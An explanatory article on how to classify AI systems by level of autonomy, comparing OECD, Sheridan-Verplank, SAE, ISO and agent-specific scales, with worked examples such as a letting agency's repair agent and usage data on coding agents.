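# Levels of automation in AI systems: assessing autonomy together with technology

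## What autonomy means in an AI system

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it can act without human involvement. Companies and regulators sort systems into levels of autonomy, from software that only gives advice to machines that work with nobody present. They use the level to help decide how closely people need to watch a system. The level is useful for this, but it leaves out much about the system.

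Suppose a factory has two machines that measure the thickness of metal parts, and each recalibrates itself every night with no person involved. One measures a steel block of known thickness and subtracts the error from every measurement it makes the next day, using a formula that never changes. The other uses a model that predicts the correction from the day's readings, the temperature and the hours since the last service, and the model keeps adjusting itself as new readings come in. Nobody approves the correction on either machine or has a chance to veto it, so both are at the highest level of automation.

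The two machines still need different oversight. An engineer can test the formula machine across its whole range before use, and the result holds until somebody alters the machine or a part wears out. (A chipped steel block would throw off every measurement, so an occasional check against a second block is still worthwhile.) The same test on the learning machine describes the model only as it was that day, and three months later the model will have changed. *What is AI?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, explains that adaptation after deployment can undo the assurances about safety and performance given at deployment, and that an assessor would have to vouch for every later version of the system under every possible run of data. The learning machine therefore needs checks for as long as it learns,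 and a way to return to an earlier version when a check fails.

### Automation, autonomy, capability, permission, oversight

*Automation* means using a machine to perform a function that a person could perform. A pocket calculator automates long division completely, but it does nothing until somebody presses the keys. *Autonomy* concerns how much a system can do without such human input. The definition that opens this section comes from the OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which gives policy makers a common set of headings for describing a system.

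The word "can" in that definition is ambiguous, since it might refer to what the system is able to do or to what its designers and owners let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, where an agent is software built around AI models that takes actions in some environment. By this definition, a very able agent that must consult its user before each step has low autonomy, while an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has high autonomy. Defining autonomy by design is better for assessing a system because it separates *capability* (what the system is able to do) from *permission* (what it may do without asking).

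An AI system may be capable of more than it is permitted to do, just as an accountant may know how to make a payment and still need a signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that the oil company ExxonMobil deliberately restricts to less than they could do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could plan and run a repair from start to finish, but a person supervises and approves the consequential steps because a careless repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down the well, and there is no outside record to check the system's answers against.

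Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil treat a system's capability as the upper limit on the autonomy it can be given. Within that limit, the organisation sets permissions according to risk, so a less capable system may get more freedom than a more capable one if its scope is narrow enough. The formula machine, for example, can do only one calculation, but it may run that calculation every night without approval. The team leaves evaluation of its framework to later work, so it is not yet known whether assigning permissions this way leads to better decisions.

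In everyday use, too, AI systems tend to be allowed to do less than they can. Anthropic studied how its staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, from August to December 2025. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Even so, the company concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. Inferring a system's level of autonomy from its test scores misses this gap, yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

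*Oversight* covers the people, information, powers and technical checks that reveal errors and allow a person or device to stop or correct them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the human part as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A supervisor who is assigned to watch a system but has no means of stopping it would not meet this demanding standard.

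Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for a gradual decline over many cases and retraining the model. This distinction matters for the two measuring machines, which have no real-time supervisor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that a system can gain autonomy only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. That is true almost by definition when someone supervises each action. It seems too strong for systemic oversight, because a technician can review a month of corrections without reducing the machine's autonomy in making each one.

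### The four levels of action autonomy

The OECD's 2022 framework has four levels of what it calls action autonomy, a typology it traces to aviation and credits to Endsley (1987). Other scales have more levels, but these four are enough to show what changes from one level to the next. The table shows a home heating controller at each level, just after its app has inferred that the house is empty.

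| Level | OECD term | Rule | The heating controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | No action autonomy | The system only recommends; a person decides and acts | The app suggests 16 °C, and somebody turns the dial or ignores the suggestion |
| Human in the loop | Low action autonomy | The system acts only if a person agrees | The app asks whether to go down to 16 °C, and the heating changes after somebody taps "yes" |
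| Human on the loop | Medium action autonomy | The system acts unless a person vetoes | The app gives ten minutes' notice, and the heating goes down unless somebody taps "cancel" |
| Human out of the loop | High action autonomy | The system acts without human involvement | The heating goes down, and the household finds out from the cold |

Now suppose the app is wrong because somebody is at home, asleep, with the phone in another room. With human support or a human in the loop, the house stays warm. With a human on the loop, the heating goes down after ten minutes, as it would with the human out of the loop. The person could have vetoed the change, but only if they had seen the notice in time.

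So the step from approval to veto is bigger than "low" and "medium" suggest. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. No action can pass the gate without the person, whereas the switch can divert or stop an action that would go ahead by default. If the person is missing or distracted, actions are delayed or missed when approval is required, and errors go unchecked when the person can only veto.

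Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so an operator who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading is still in the loop. The level describes where the person stands in the chain of events. An assessor has to find out separately whether that person has the time, knowledge and authority to do any good there.

A level also applies to a particular function, so one machine may have several levels. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated vehicle that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. Its lane changes have a human in the loop, and its routing has a human on the loop. A person can influence the braking only through settings made beforehand, such as how sensitive the trigger is.

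### Autonomy in action and the method of learning

The OECD also uses self-driving cars in its framework to show that a system can be autonomous in how it acts even though its recognition is not autonomous. A self-driving car recognises what is around it, works out what to do, and can act on the road without human supervision. But the way it learned to recognise things depended heavily on people, who labelled the objects in images. A neural network (a model that learns its own internal settings from examples) then adjusted itself until its answers matched the labels, a method called supervised learning.

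The wording is a little awkward because it uses one word for two things. People labelled pedestrians while developers were building the model, but the car recognises them without human help once it is on the road. The underlying observation is still right. How freely a system acts and how it acquired its abilities are separate facts, and you can't infer one from the other.

Systems combine different levels of autonomy with different technologies. A music recommender may learn from its listener for years and still only suggest songs, which the listener plays or skips. The formula machine acts with nobody involved and has learned nothing. Among control systems, the OECD groups domestic heating controllers with large industrial systems that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error from feedback on its results. A single car can also combine technologies.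 According to the framework, developers often use rules written by people, such as those for speed limits and acceptable turns, together with vision systems that learned from labelled images.

Continued learning, in which a model changes after deployment because of the data it processes in use, is another separate matter. A model trained on labelled images may stay fixed once the car it runs in is sold, or it may keep changing.

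How a system learns and who controls its actions are not entirely separate. The OECD points out that at the three lower levels, the person who uses a system may also be helping to train it. If the heating app learns from its users, each "yes" or "no" decides tonight's temperature and also becomes an example for the model. Removing the person from the loop ends those corrections, so a change of level can alter what the model learns from as well as who controls the action.

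People seem to find a system's level of autonomy easier to identify than how its model learned. In user tests of the framework reported by the OECD (2022), action autonomy was among the items that participants classified more accurately or consistently, and a majority chose the right level for all but two of the systems. They were less accurate or consistent in classifying how the model had acquired its capabilities. This is to be expected, since people can see who takes an action but not how the model was trained. An assessment that records only the level of autonomy therefore omits how the model learned, which is harder to identify.

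The level of autonomy can be hard to assign, even for specialists. In a presentation of the framework, the OECD (2022) classified GPT-3, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, as having low autonomy because a person must act to use the text. By the framework's definitions, this looks more like no action autonomy, because the person decides whether to use the text and the system does nothing further once the person accepts it. The same slide correctly uses a separate entry for whether the model evolves during operation.

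### Why policy took up the idea

Policy makers want to know which systems need which safeguards, and autonomy is an obvious place to start. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* argues that levels of autonomy help determine where and when different kinds of oversight are necessary, so an agent following a predefined workflow might need little oversight and one that acts independently might need rigorous checks. It adds that the field has no standard way to classify or measure the degree of autonomy.

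The OECD's definition of an AI system covers adaptiveness as well as autonomy. Member countries approved the current version in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can influence physical or virtual environments. It adds, "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." The earlier version mentioned only autonomy. The OECD calls adaptation after deployment highly significant for regulation, for the same reason that the learning machine is hard to certify.

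The memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act" without human involvement, whereas the 2022 framework refers only to acting. The broader definition blurs the distinction that the self-driving car example was meant to illustrate, and it overlaps with adaptiveness, which the memorandum lists separately. The narrower definition is easier to work with. It fairly describes the two measuring machines as having the same autonomy but different adaptiveness.

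The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from March 2026, keeps autonomy and adaptiveness separate. It suggests that governance could sort systems by both properties, as well as by the field they work in and how widely their effects reach.

Whether the formula machine counts as an AI system is debatable, since a fixed subtraction doesn't infer very much. The OECD concedes that no clear line separates AI from other software. It also notes that a simple system can still carry risk and still need someone to assure its safety, although the assurance may be simpler to provide. This applies to the formula machine whether or not it counts as AI.

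## Choosing a scale and assigning a level

Before assigning a level, assessors have to define the system and what it does. Suppose a company that manages rental flats installs an AI agent to handle repair requests. The agent reads tenants' messages, judges how urgent each problem is, picks a plumber or an electrician, and books a visit. It needs a level for each of these functions, as does the automated vehicle that changes lanes, picks routes and brakes.

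### Boundary, functions and people

The assessor first sets the system's boundary by deciding what counts as part of it. The repair agent might run on one company's language model and another company's booking software, while the agency's bank refuses any payment above £300. If the boundary includes the bank's limit, the system cannot overspend; if it doesn't, the record should state that the agent could overspend and that the bank prevents it. Such mixed ownership is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. According to the index, when a business builds its own agent on another company's platform, neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

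The assessor also records the operating conditions, meaning the tasks, surroundings and limits for which the level holds. For the repair agent, these might be repairs costing up to £300 in the forty flats the agency manages. If the agency takes on an office block, someone has to assess the agent again.

Then the assessor lists the functions and gives each one a level. The OECD's four levels are enough for this example.

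| Function | Level | Who is involved, and what they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | Human out of the loop | Nobody checks the sorting; the manager can switch off the whole agent |
| Ranking repairs by urgency | Human on the loop | The manager sees the ranking and can change it |
| Booking a repair under £100 | Human on the loop | The manager can cancel within 30 minutes |
| Booking a repair from £100 to £300 | Human in the loop | The manager must approve each booking |

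The bookings are split by price because a single level would be wrong for one of the two groups. The last column can also change the level. If the manager goes home at five and the agent keeps booking small repairs, nobody is there to cancel them, so the evening bookings need their own row, with the human out of the loop.

The record should name a person or a post, because "the user" may not be a person. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the original request, including other AI agents. A booking with "the user's approval" might therefore have been approved only by another program.

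It should also state what that person can stop. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. They found none for four other agents, even though these run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A manager who has to halt all repairs to cancel one doubtful visit will probably let the visit go ahead.

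Some forms require a single level for the whole system. Entering the highest level among the functions that can do harm is safer than entering an average, provided the full list of function levels stays attached.

### What each scale measures

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors from a distance, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan explains in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system either is automated or isn't.

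At level 1 of their scale, the computer gives no help. It offers a set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts alone. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, does so when its own rules call for it at level 9, and never does so at level 10. The OECD's scale puts all four of these levels under "human out of the loop". The differences between them matter for oversight, because people can correct a mistake afterwards only if they learn of it.

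Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the ladder but applied it separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information but leaves people to decide and act, while a sprinkler system does all four. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, designers first consider the effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

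SAE J3016, the car industry's scale, also takes the surroundings into account. It distinguishes levels by how bounded the environment is (the operational design domain), who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong (the fallback), as Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering and speed while a person drives. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 car provides its own fallback within a limited domain, and a level 5 car does so anywhere.

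A level 4 taxi that works in one district may need no more help on its own streets than a level 5 car would, but the level 5 car can drive in more places. An assessor can also consider where a system can work and how much help it needs there when the system has nothing to do with driving. For example, if a tenant writes in a language that the repair agent can't handle, the assessor can check whether the message goes to the manager or sits unread.

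ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology published in 2022, can confuse people because it defines "autonomy" much more narrowly than usual. Its scale runs from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation to autonomy, the level at which a system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside control. By that definition, the learning measuring machine is fully automated but not autonomous, since it adjusts its corrections and not its purpose. Anyone who reads "not autonomous" in a supplier's documents should check which definition the supplier uses.

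Feng and colleagues base their scale for AI agents on the user's role. They illustrate it with a single agent that has the same model and tools throughout and always receives the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- Level 1, *operator*: the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
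- Level 2, *collaborator*: the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- Level 3, *consultant*: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control directly.
- Level 4, *approver*: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a yes to something consequential.
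- Level 5, *observer*: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

Approval is near the bottom of the OECD's scale, as "low" autonomy, but near the top of this one. The OECD's level describes a single action, which can't happen without the person, whereas the role of approver describes a whole task, in which the agent may take 300 actions and ask about three of them. An assessor who translates "approver" into "low autonomy" would overlook the 297 actions the agent takes without asking.

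The OECD's four levels per function work well for recording who controls each action, along with a note on whether the system reports what it did. The driving scale supplies the questions about domain and fallback, and the user roles suit agents that work through long tasks in conversation with a user. The number of levels matters less. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels of permitted autonomy for ExxonMobil because five separated the meaningful differences and stayed usable in governance reviews, and they accept that other organisations may want more or fewer.

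### One coding agent on three scales

The level of autonomy assigned to Anthropic's Claude Code can vary widely with its permission settings. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users can also turn off all permission prompts, which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

The agent's decisions need to be assessed separately. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write).

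| Scale | Default settings | All permission prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, ten levels | 5: the agent edits a file or runs a command if the user approves | 7: the agent acts, and the user sees what it did |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, a level for each function | Reading and analysing code: largely automatic. Decisions: shared. Edits and commands: need approval | Edits and commands become automatic; the other entries stay the same |
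| Feng and colleagues, five user roles | Collaborator or consultant (2 or 3) | Consultant or approver (3 or 4) |

Turning off the prompts moves the agent up two levels on the ten-level scale and changes one of the four functions. It may change nothing on the scale of user roles, because the agent still stops to let the user choose between approaches, which keeps the user in the role of consultant. Placing an agent by user role takes some judgement. Coding agents don't all belong at the same level, since Feng and colleagues put two (from Replit and GitHub) at consultant and two others (Devin and SWE-agent) at approver. They based these placements on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

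None of the three scales measures what the agent can access. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's tools away from anything dangerous. An agent that works without prompts in the sandbox has the same levels as one that works without prompts on a company's live servers, even though it can do far less damage.

### The objection to ladders

Some researchers think that ranking systems by level is a mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, took this view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In slides on its findings, the Board recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and instead develop a reference framework for autonomous systems. The Board thought that levels led designers to focus on the computer rather than on the collaboration between the computer and its operators.

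The proposed framework had three facets, which ClearanceJobs (2012), a news site for defence workers, lists as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. Roughly, designers would ask which people in the chain of command the system helps, how the division of work shifts during a mission, and what trade-offs they are making. Of the three, the timeline is the hardest to capture with a fixed level. The letting agency's manager can look at every booking in an ordinary week but, with the same settings, may look at none during a cold snap when twenty boilers are out.

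*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) discusses the Board's report. The first myth on its list, which the University of Colorado Boulder reproduces, is that autonomy has only one dimension. Autonomy involves both self-sufficiency, which is how well a system can manage without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capability and permission, and a single scale combines the two. The second myth is that clearly separated levels of autonomy exist at all.

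Sheridan had doubts as well. He remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, according to a 2020 article by Ben Shneiderman on the STS Roundtable site. Shneiderman himself objects that a ladder of levels can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control, and that it implies full automation is the goal. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure but lets the photographer override either one doesn't fit on it.

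Giving each function its own level partly answers this, because one number no longer stands for a whole machine and the levels show where people still take part. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the approach, arguing that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of the concerns about its usefulness in design. The approach does seem to meet only some of them. Shneiderman accepts that the four functions refine the ladder but finds the same message in them, since each function still has its own ladder. A list of functions and levels also leaves out how well the person and the machine work together.

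The objection is stronger against using levels to design a system than against using them to describe one. A designer who aims for a higher level may automate something that people would have done better. An assessor asks the narrower question of who can prevent or stop a given action, and a level indicates this reasonably well as long as nobody treats it as a score.

### How reliably people assign levels

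A scale is of little use if two people apply it to the same system and get different answers. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a test of such consistency by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET had developed four frameworks in discussions with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security.

| Framework | Labels for autonomy | Other headings |
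|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven more, including sector, data structure and task |

361 people made 1,831 classifications in two rounds, in September and December 2020. CSET recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. All were in the United States and had at least a high-school education, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. Each person read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and classified them using one of the frameworks. CSET counted an answer as accurate if it matched the experts' answer.

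People rated impact much more accurately than autonomy. With Framework C, which did best of the three short frameworks, the average person matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. Random guessing among three labels would match 33% of either. The average across all frameworks and headings was 51%.

Aiken also checked whether people agreed with one another, requiring at least 65% of them to choose the same level for a system. With Framework C, five of the eight systems met this threshold for impact and two met it for autonomy. With Framework D, only a system that predicts drug interactions met it for autonomy, and 76% of people chose medium where the experts had chosen low. Scientists evaluate that system's output before anyone acts on it, so "no action autonomy" seems to fit the OECD's published definitions better than either answer. Aiken reports some disagreement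 among the experts too, and so treats accuracy as the weaker measure.

The 65% threshold makes the results look a little worse than they are. When Aiken lowered it to a simple majority, the share of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for D. Often most people chose the same level, but a large minority chose others.

Eleven government officials also took part, and they matched the experts on 58% of their ratings, compared with 52% for the crowd. They too were more consistent about impact (57% of ratings) than about autonomy (29%). With only eleven people, this is only a hint that professionals don't find autonomy easy to rate.

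The report concludes that descriptive labels (action, decision, perception) work better than "high, medium, low". They probably help, but the experiment can't isolate their effect. Framework A, which had the vague labels, was used in the first round by different respondents, and it also had a longer definition of autonomy and an extra level. Framework B had vague labels and a short definition, and people using it were about as accurate on average as those using Framework C.

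The descriptive labels are also easier to assign, because they record how far the machine gets before a person takes over, from flagging information to recommending to acting. They don't distinguish approval from veto, so an assessor who cares about that difference has to ask about it separately. A good way to combine the two approaches is to first split the work into functions, described in plain words, and then ask what the person can do about each one.

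A written summary of the levels also seems to help. In the first round, some respondents had a one-page rubric and others didn't. Those without it got only 43% of their ratings right, and Aiken reports that consistent and accurate classifications dropped significantly when it was missing.

The OECD's public consultation in June 2021 nearly replicated the survey, using similar questions about the same systems and an expanded version of Framework D. It produced more than 160 further classifications. The OECD's own user tests, mentioned earlier, gave a more favorable picture of how people judge autonomy. However, the participants and the framework had changed, and a simple majority is an easier standard than 65%, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A sensible precaution is for two people to assign levels independently from the same written definitions and discuss every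 mismatch. A mismatch often means that the system's description omits a fact, such as what the system is for or who acts on its output.

### Declared levels and observed levels

So far the level has come from a description of the system, usually the developer's. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, should certify it. Their *autonomy certificate* would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

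Evaluators could use a certificate to decide what to focus on. They might test long-term planning in an agent at level 4 or 5, and judgement about when to consult the user in an agent at level 2 or 3. The certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed, so adding a database tool would require a renewal, though perhaps a quick one. This seems hard to apply to a model that keeps learning, because its specifications change every day.

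Feng and colleagues also point out that neighbouring levels can carry nearly the same risk. An agent that can make money illegally after one click of approval isn't much safer than one that needs no click, so a level 4 certificate would give little assurance of safety in that case.

Public documents are the easiest evidence to obtain of an agent's real level. Staufer and colleagues used the five user roles to classify their 30 agents from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, without running experiments. One product often covered several levels. ChatGPT's interface, for example, runs from answering questions (level 1) to taking actions on websites (level 4), and users may not anticipate which request will set off real actions. On HubSpot's platform for business agents, people work closely with the software while they design an agent (levels 1 to 3), but the finished agent can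 run at level 5 when a change in the data triggers it. An assessor who watched only the design stage would therefore rate the agent far too low. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but an agent with an automatic trigger can work in the background without it.

An agent's code is better evidence of its autonomy than its marketing material. Cihon and colleagues inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application on its possible actions, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people and how visible its work is. Much of the scoring relied on particular settings in the code, such as the one that determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only about when to end, or never. The researchers scored seven of the ten applications as never consulting the user.

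The raters agreed with one another fairly well. Their overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in the framework's settings.

Settings can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to always seek human input may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so the person has something more like a veto than an approval. An application may also consult a person through one agent while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem, that counting approvals doesn't settle the level. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click,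 and suggest that the answer depends on which actions need approval.

Code inspection also can't show how the agent and its user interact, so Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least user involvement it needs determines its level.

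This test would be informative, but it doesn't quite measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. It measures how much help an agent needs, and an assessor also has to know how much help the agent gets. An agent that runs unsupervised and does its job badly would fail the early rounds and receive a low level, even though nobody was involved in its work. The measuring machine with the chipped steel block would have the same problem.

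Observing an agent at work can reveal another kind of gap. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rated a group of language-model agents on Mirsky's six-level scale. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, while a level 3 agent can also monitor its own limits well enough to recognise when a situation exceeds them and start a handover to a person. The study placed its agents below level 3, since getting stuck and waiting didn't meet that requirement. A list of features might describe both waiting and starting a handover as "asks for help".

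Usage data show how people use the controls they have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Duration is a rough guide to autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous, while harder tasks take longer and make it appear more autonomous.

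The figures on approval and interruption are more directly relevant to the level. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Stepping in when something goes wrong suits software, where people can run the code to see whether it works, better than fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Whether people who approve fewer actions individually catch more or fewer errors would need a separate test.

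The same product with the same default settings therefore has different levels of autonomy for different users, and sometimes for the same user in different months. Autonomy also depends partly on how many actions the agent takes per instruction. In Anthropic's later study, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve.

Claude also influenced the level of automation by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. An assessor can give some credit for this but shouldn't record it as a control, because the user has no guarantee that the agent will stop at the right moment.

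Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions. They leave out non-interactive use, where nobody is present, which is a substantial share of activity according to the company's later study.

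An organisation assessing its own system can usually assign a level more accurately because it has the logs. Suppose the letting agency's records list larger repairs as "human in the loop", but the logs show that the manager switched on automatic approval in March. Automatic approval removes the manager from the decision, which clicking "approve" without reading does not. The level for those bookings is therefore "human out of the loop" from March onwards, even if the supplier's brochure describes it differently.

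## Recording the technical characteristics that matter

The letting agency now knows who can stop each of its repair agent's actions, but not whether that person would notice a mistake in time for stopping the agent to help. That depends on how the agent works, so the assessor records ten technical characteristics next to the levels.

### How the system reaches an answer

The system may follow *written rules* or use a *learned model*. The OECD calls these symbolic and statistical models, and many systems are hybrids of the two. A quick way to tell is to ask the supplier how it would correct one wrong answer. Editing a rule means the system follows written rules, while collecting examples and retraining means it uses a learned model.

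A manager can read a rule such as "a leak above another flat is urgent", see that it overlooks leaks above the shop downstairs, and have that one rule changed. A learned model has no such rule to read and correct, so often the only way to stop its errors is to withdraw the model or block some of its outputs. These errors tend to appear in cases unlike its training data. Rules also fail in unforeseen cases, but they fail the same way every time, which makes the pattern easier to spot.

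*Deterministic output* is always the same for the same input, while *probabilistic output* can vary. To tell them apart, the assessor submits one input many times. Suppose the repair agent responds to a certain message about a dead socket by sending a plumber one time in fifty. A single test will miss the fault 98% of the time, and a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a manager reports the wrong booking, the supplier may try the same message and find nothing wrong, even though the manager's report is accurate. The log therefore has to keep the original output, because submitting the same input again may not reproduce it.

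*Explainability* is how far people can understand why the system produced an output. According to the OECD, it depends mainly on the model's design, and more complex models are harder to explain. The assessor can test an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the agent ranked a repair as urgent "because the tenant has a baby", the ranking should usually fall when the assessor removes the mention of the baby from the message. If it never does, the explanation is wrong. A manager who sees the real reason can disagree with it without having to judge the repair again from scratch, as they would with only a score of 0.31.

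Some systems also *signal uncertainty*, by attaching a confidence figure to each output or by handing over difficult cases. The assessor can collect 100 outputs marked as 90% certain and count how many were right, which should be about 90. The assessor can also try a few inputs from outside the operating conditions, such as a message in a language the agent can't handle, to see whether the confidence drops. People with a lot to monitor focus on the warnings, so they are more likely to miss an error that comes with high confidence.

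### What the system can do, and how fast

An agent with a *closed list of actions* might be able to book or cancel a visit and send tenants one of twelve standard messages. An assessor can test all of these actions. If the agent has *open-ended tools*, such as a web browser or the ability to write and run code, nobody can list everything it might do. The assessor should check which accounts the agent can log in to and what those accounts allow, because a brochure usually describes only the intended uses. Open-ended tools also make an agent harder to stop. If the manager disables the booking function, an agent with an email account can still arrange a visit by writing to the plumber.

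*Speed* matters relative to the person who is supposed to intervene. The assessor measures how long an action takes to have its effect and how long the person takes to notice, understand and stop it. If the person is slower, they can't veto the action, even if they are recorded as having a veto. The number of actions also matters. If the agent makes three bookings a minute during a cold snap and the manager takes twenty minutes to read an alert, the agent will have made sixty bookings by then, and the manager will have only ten minutes left to cancel the first.

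*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo an action, and how much effort or money that takes. It's best to test this, because a "cancel" button is weak evidence that an action can be undone. Cancelling a plumber who is already on the road may cost a call-out fee, and nobody can take back a message telling a tenant that the smell of gas can wait until Monday. When people can undo an action easily and at little expense, checking it afterwards may be enough. Otherwise, the check has to come before the action. If the system keeps learning, undoing an action may not undo what the model learned from it.

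### Linked models and shared errors

Most AI systems in use contain several *linked models*. The OECD notes that combining models often improves accuracy, but that errors can spread and multiply, especially when later models don't account for the uncertainty in earlier ones. Suppose the repair agent uses one model to translate messages, one to rank them and one to choose the trade. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

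The manager sees only the finished booking. If the translation leaves out the word "not", the other two models may process the wrong message flawlessly and with high confidence scores. The assessor should therefore ask for a diagram of the models and a log of what passes between them. Testing is harder when the parts come from different companies. According to the OECD, a single developer can plan and test a hybrid system, but not a network of separate AI systems.

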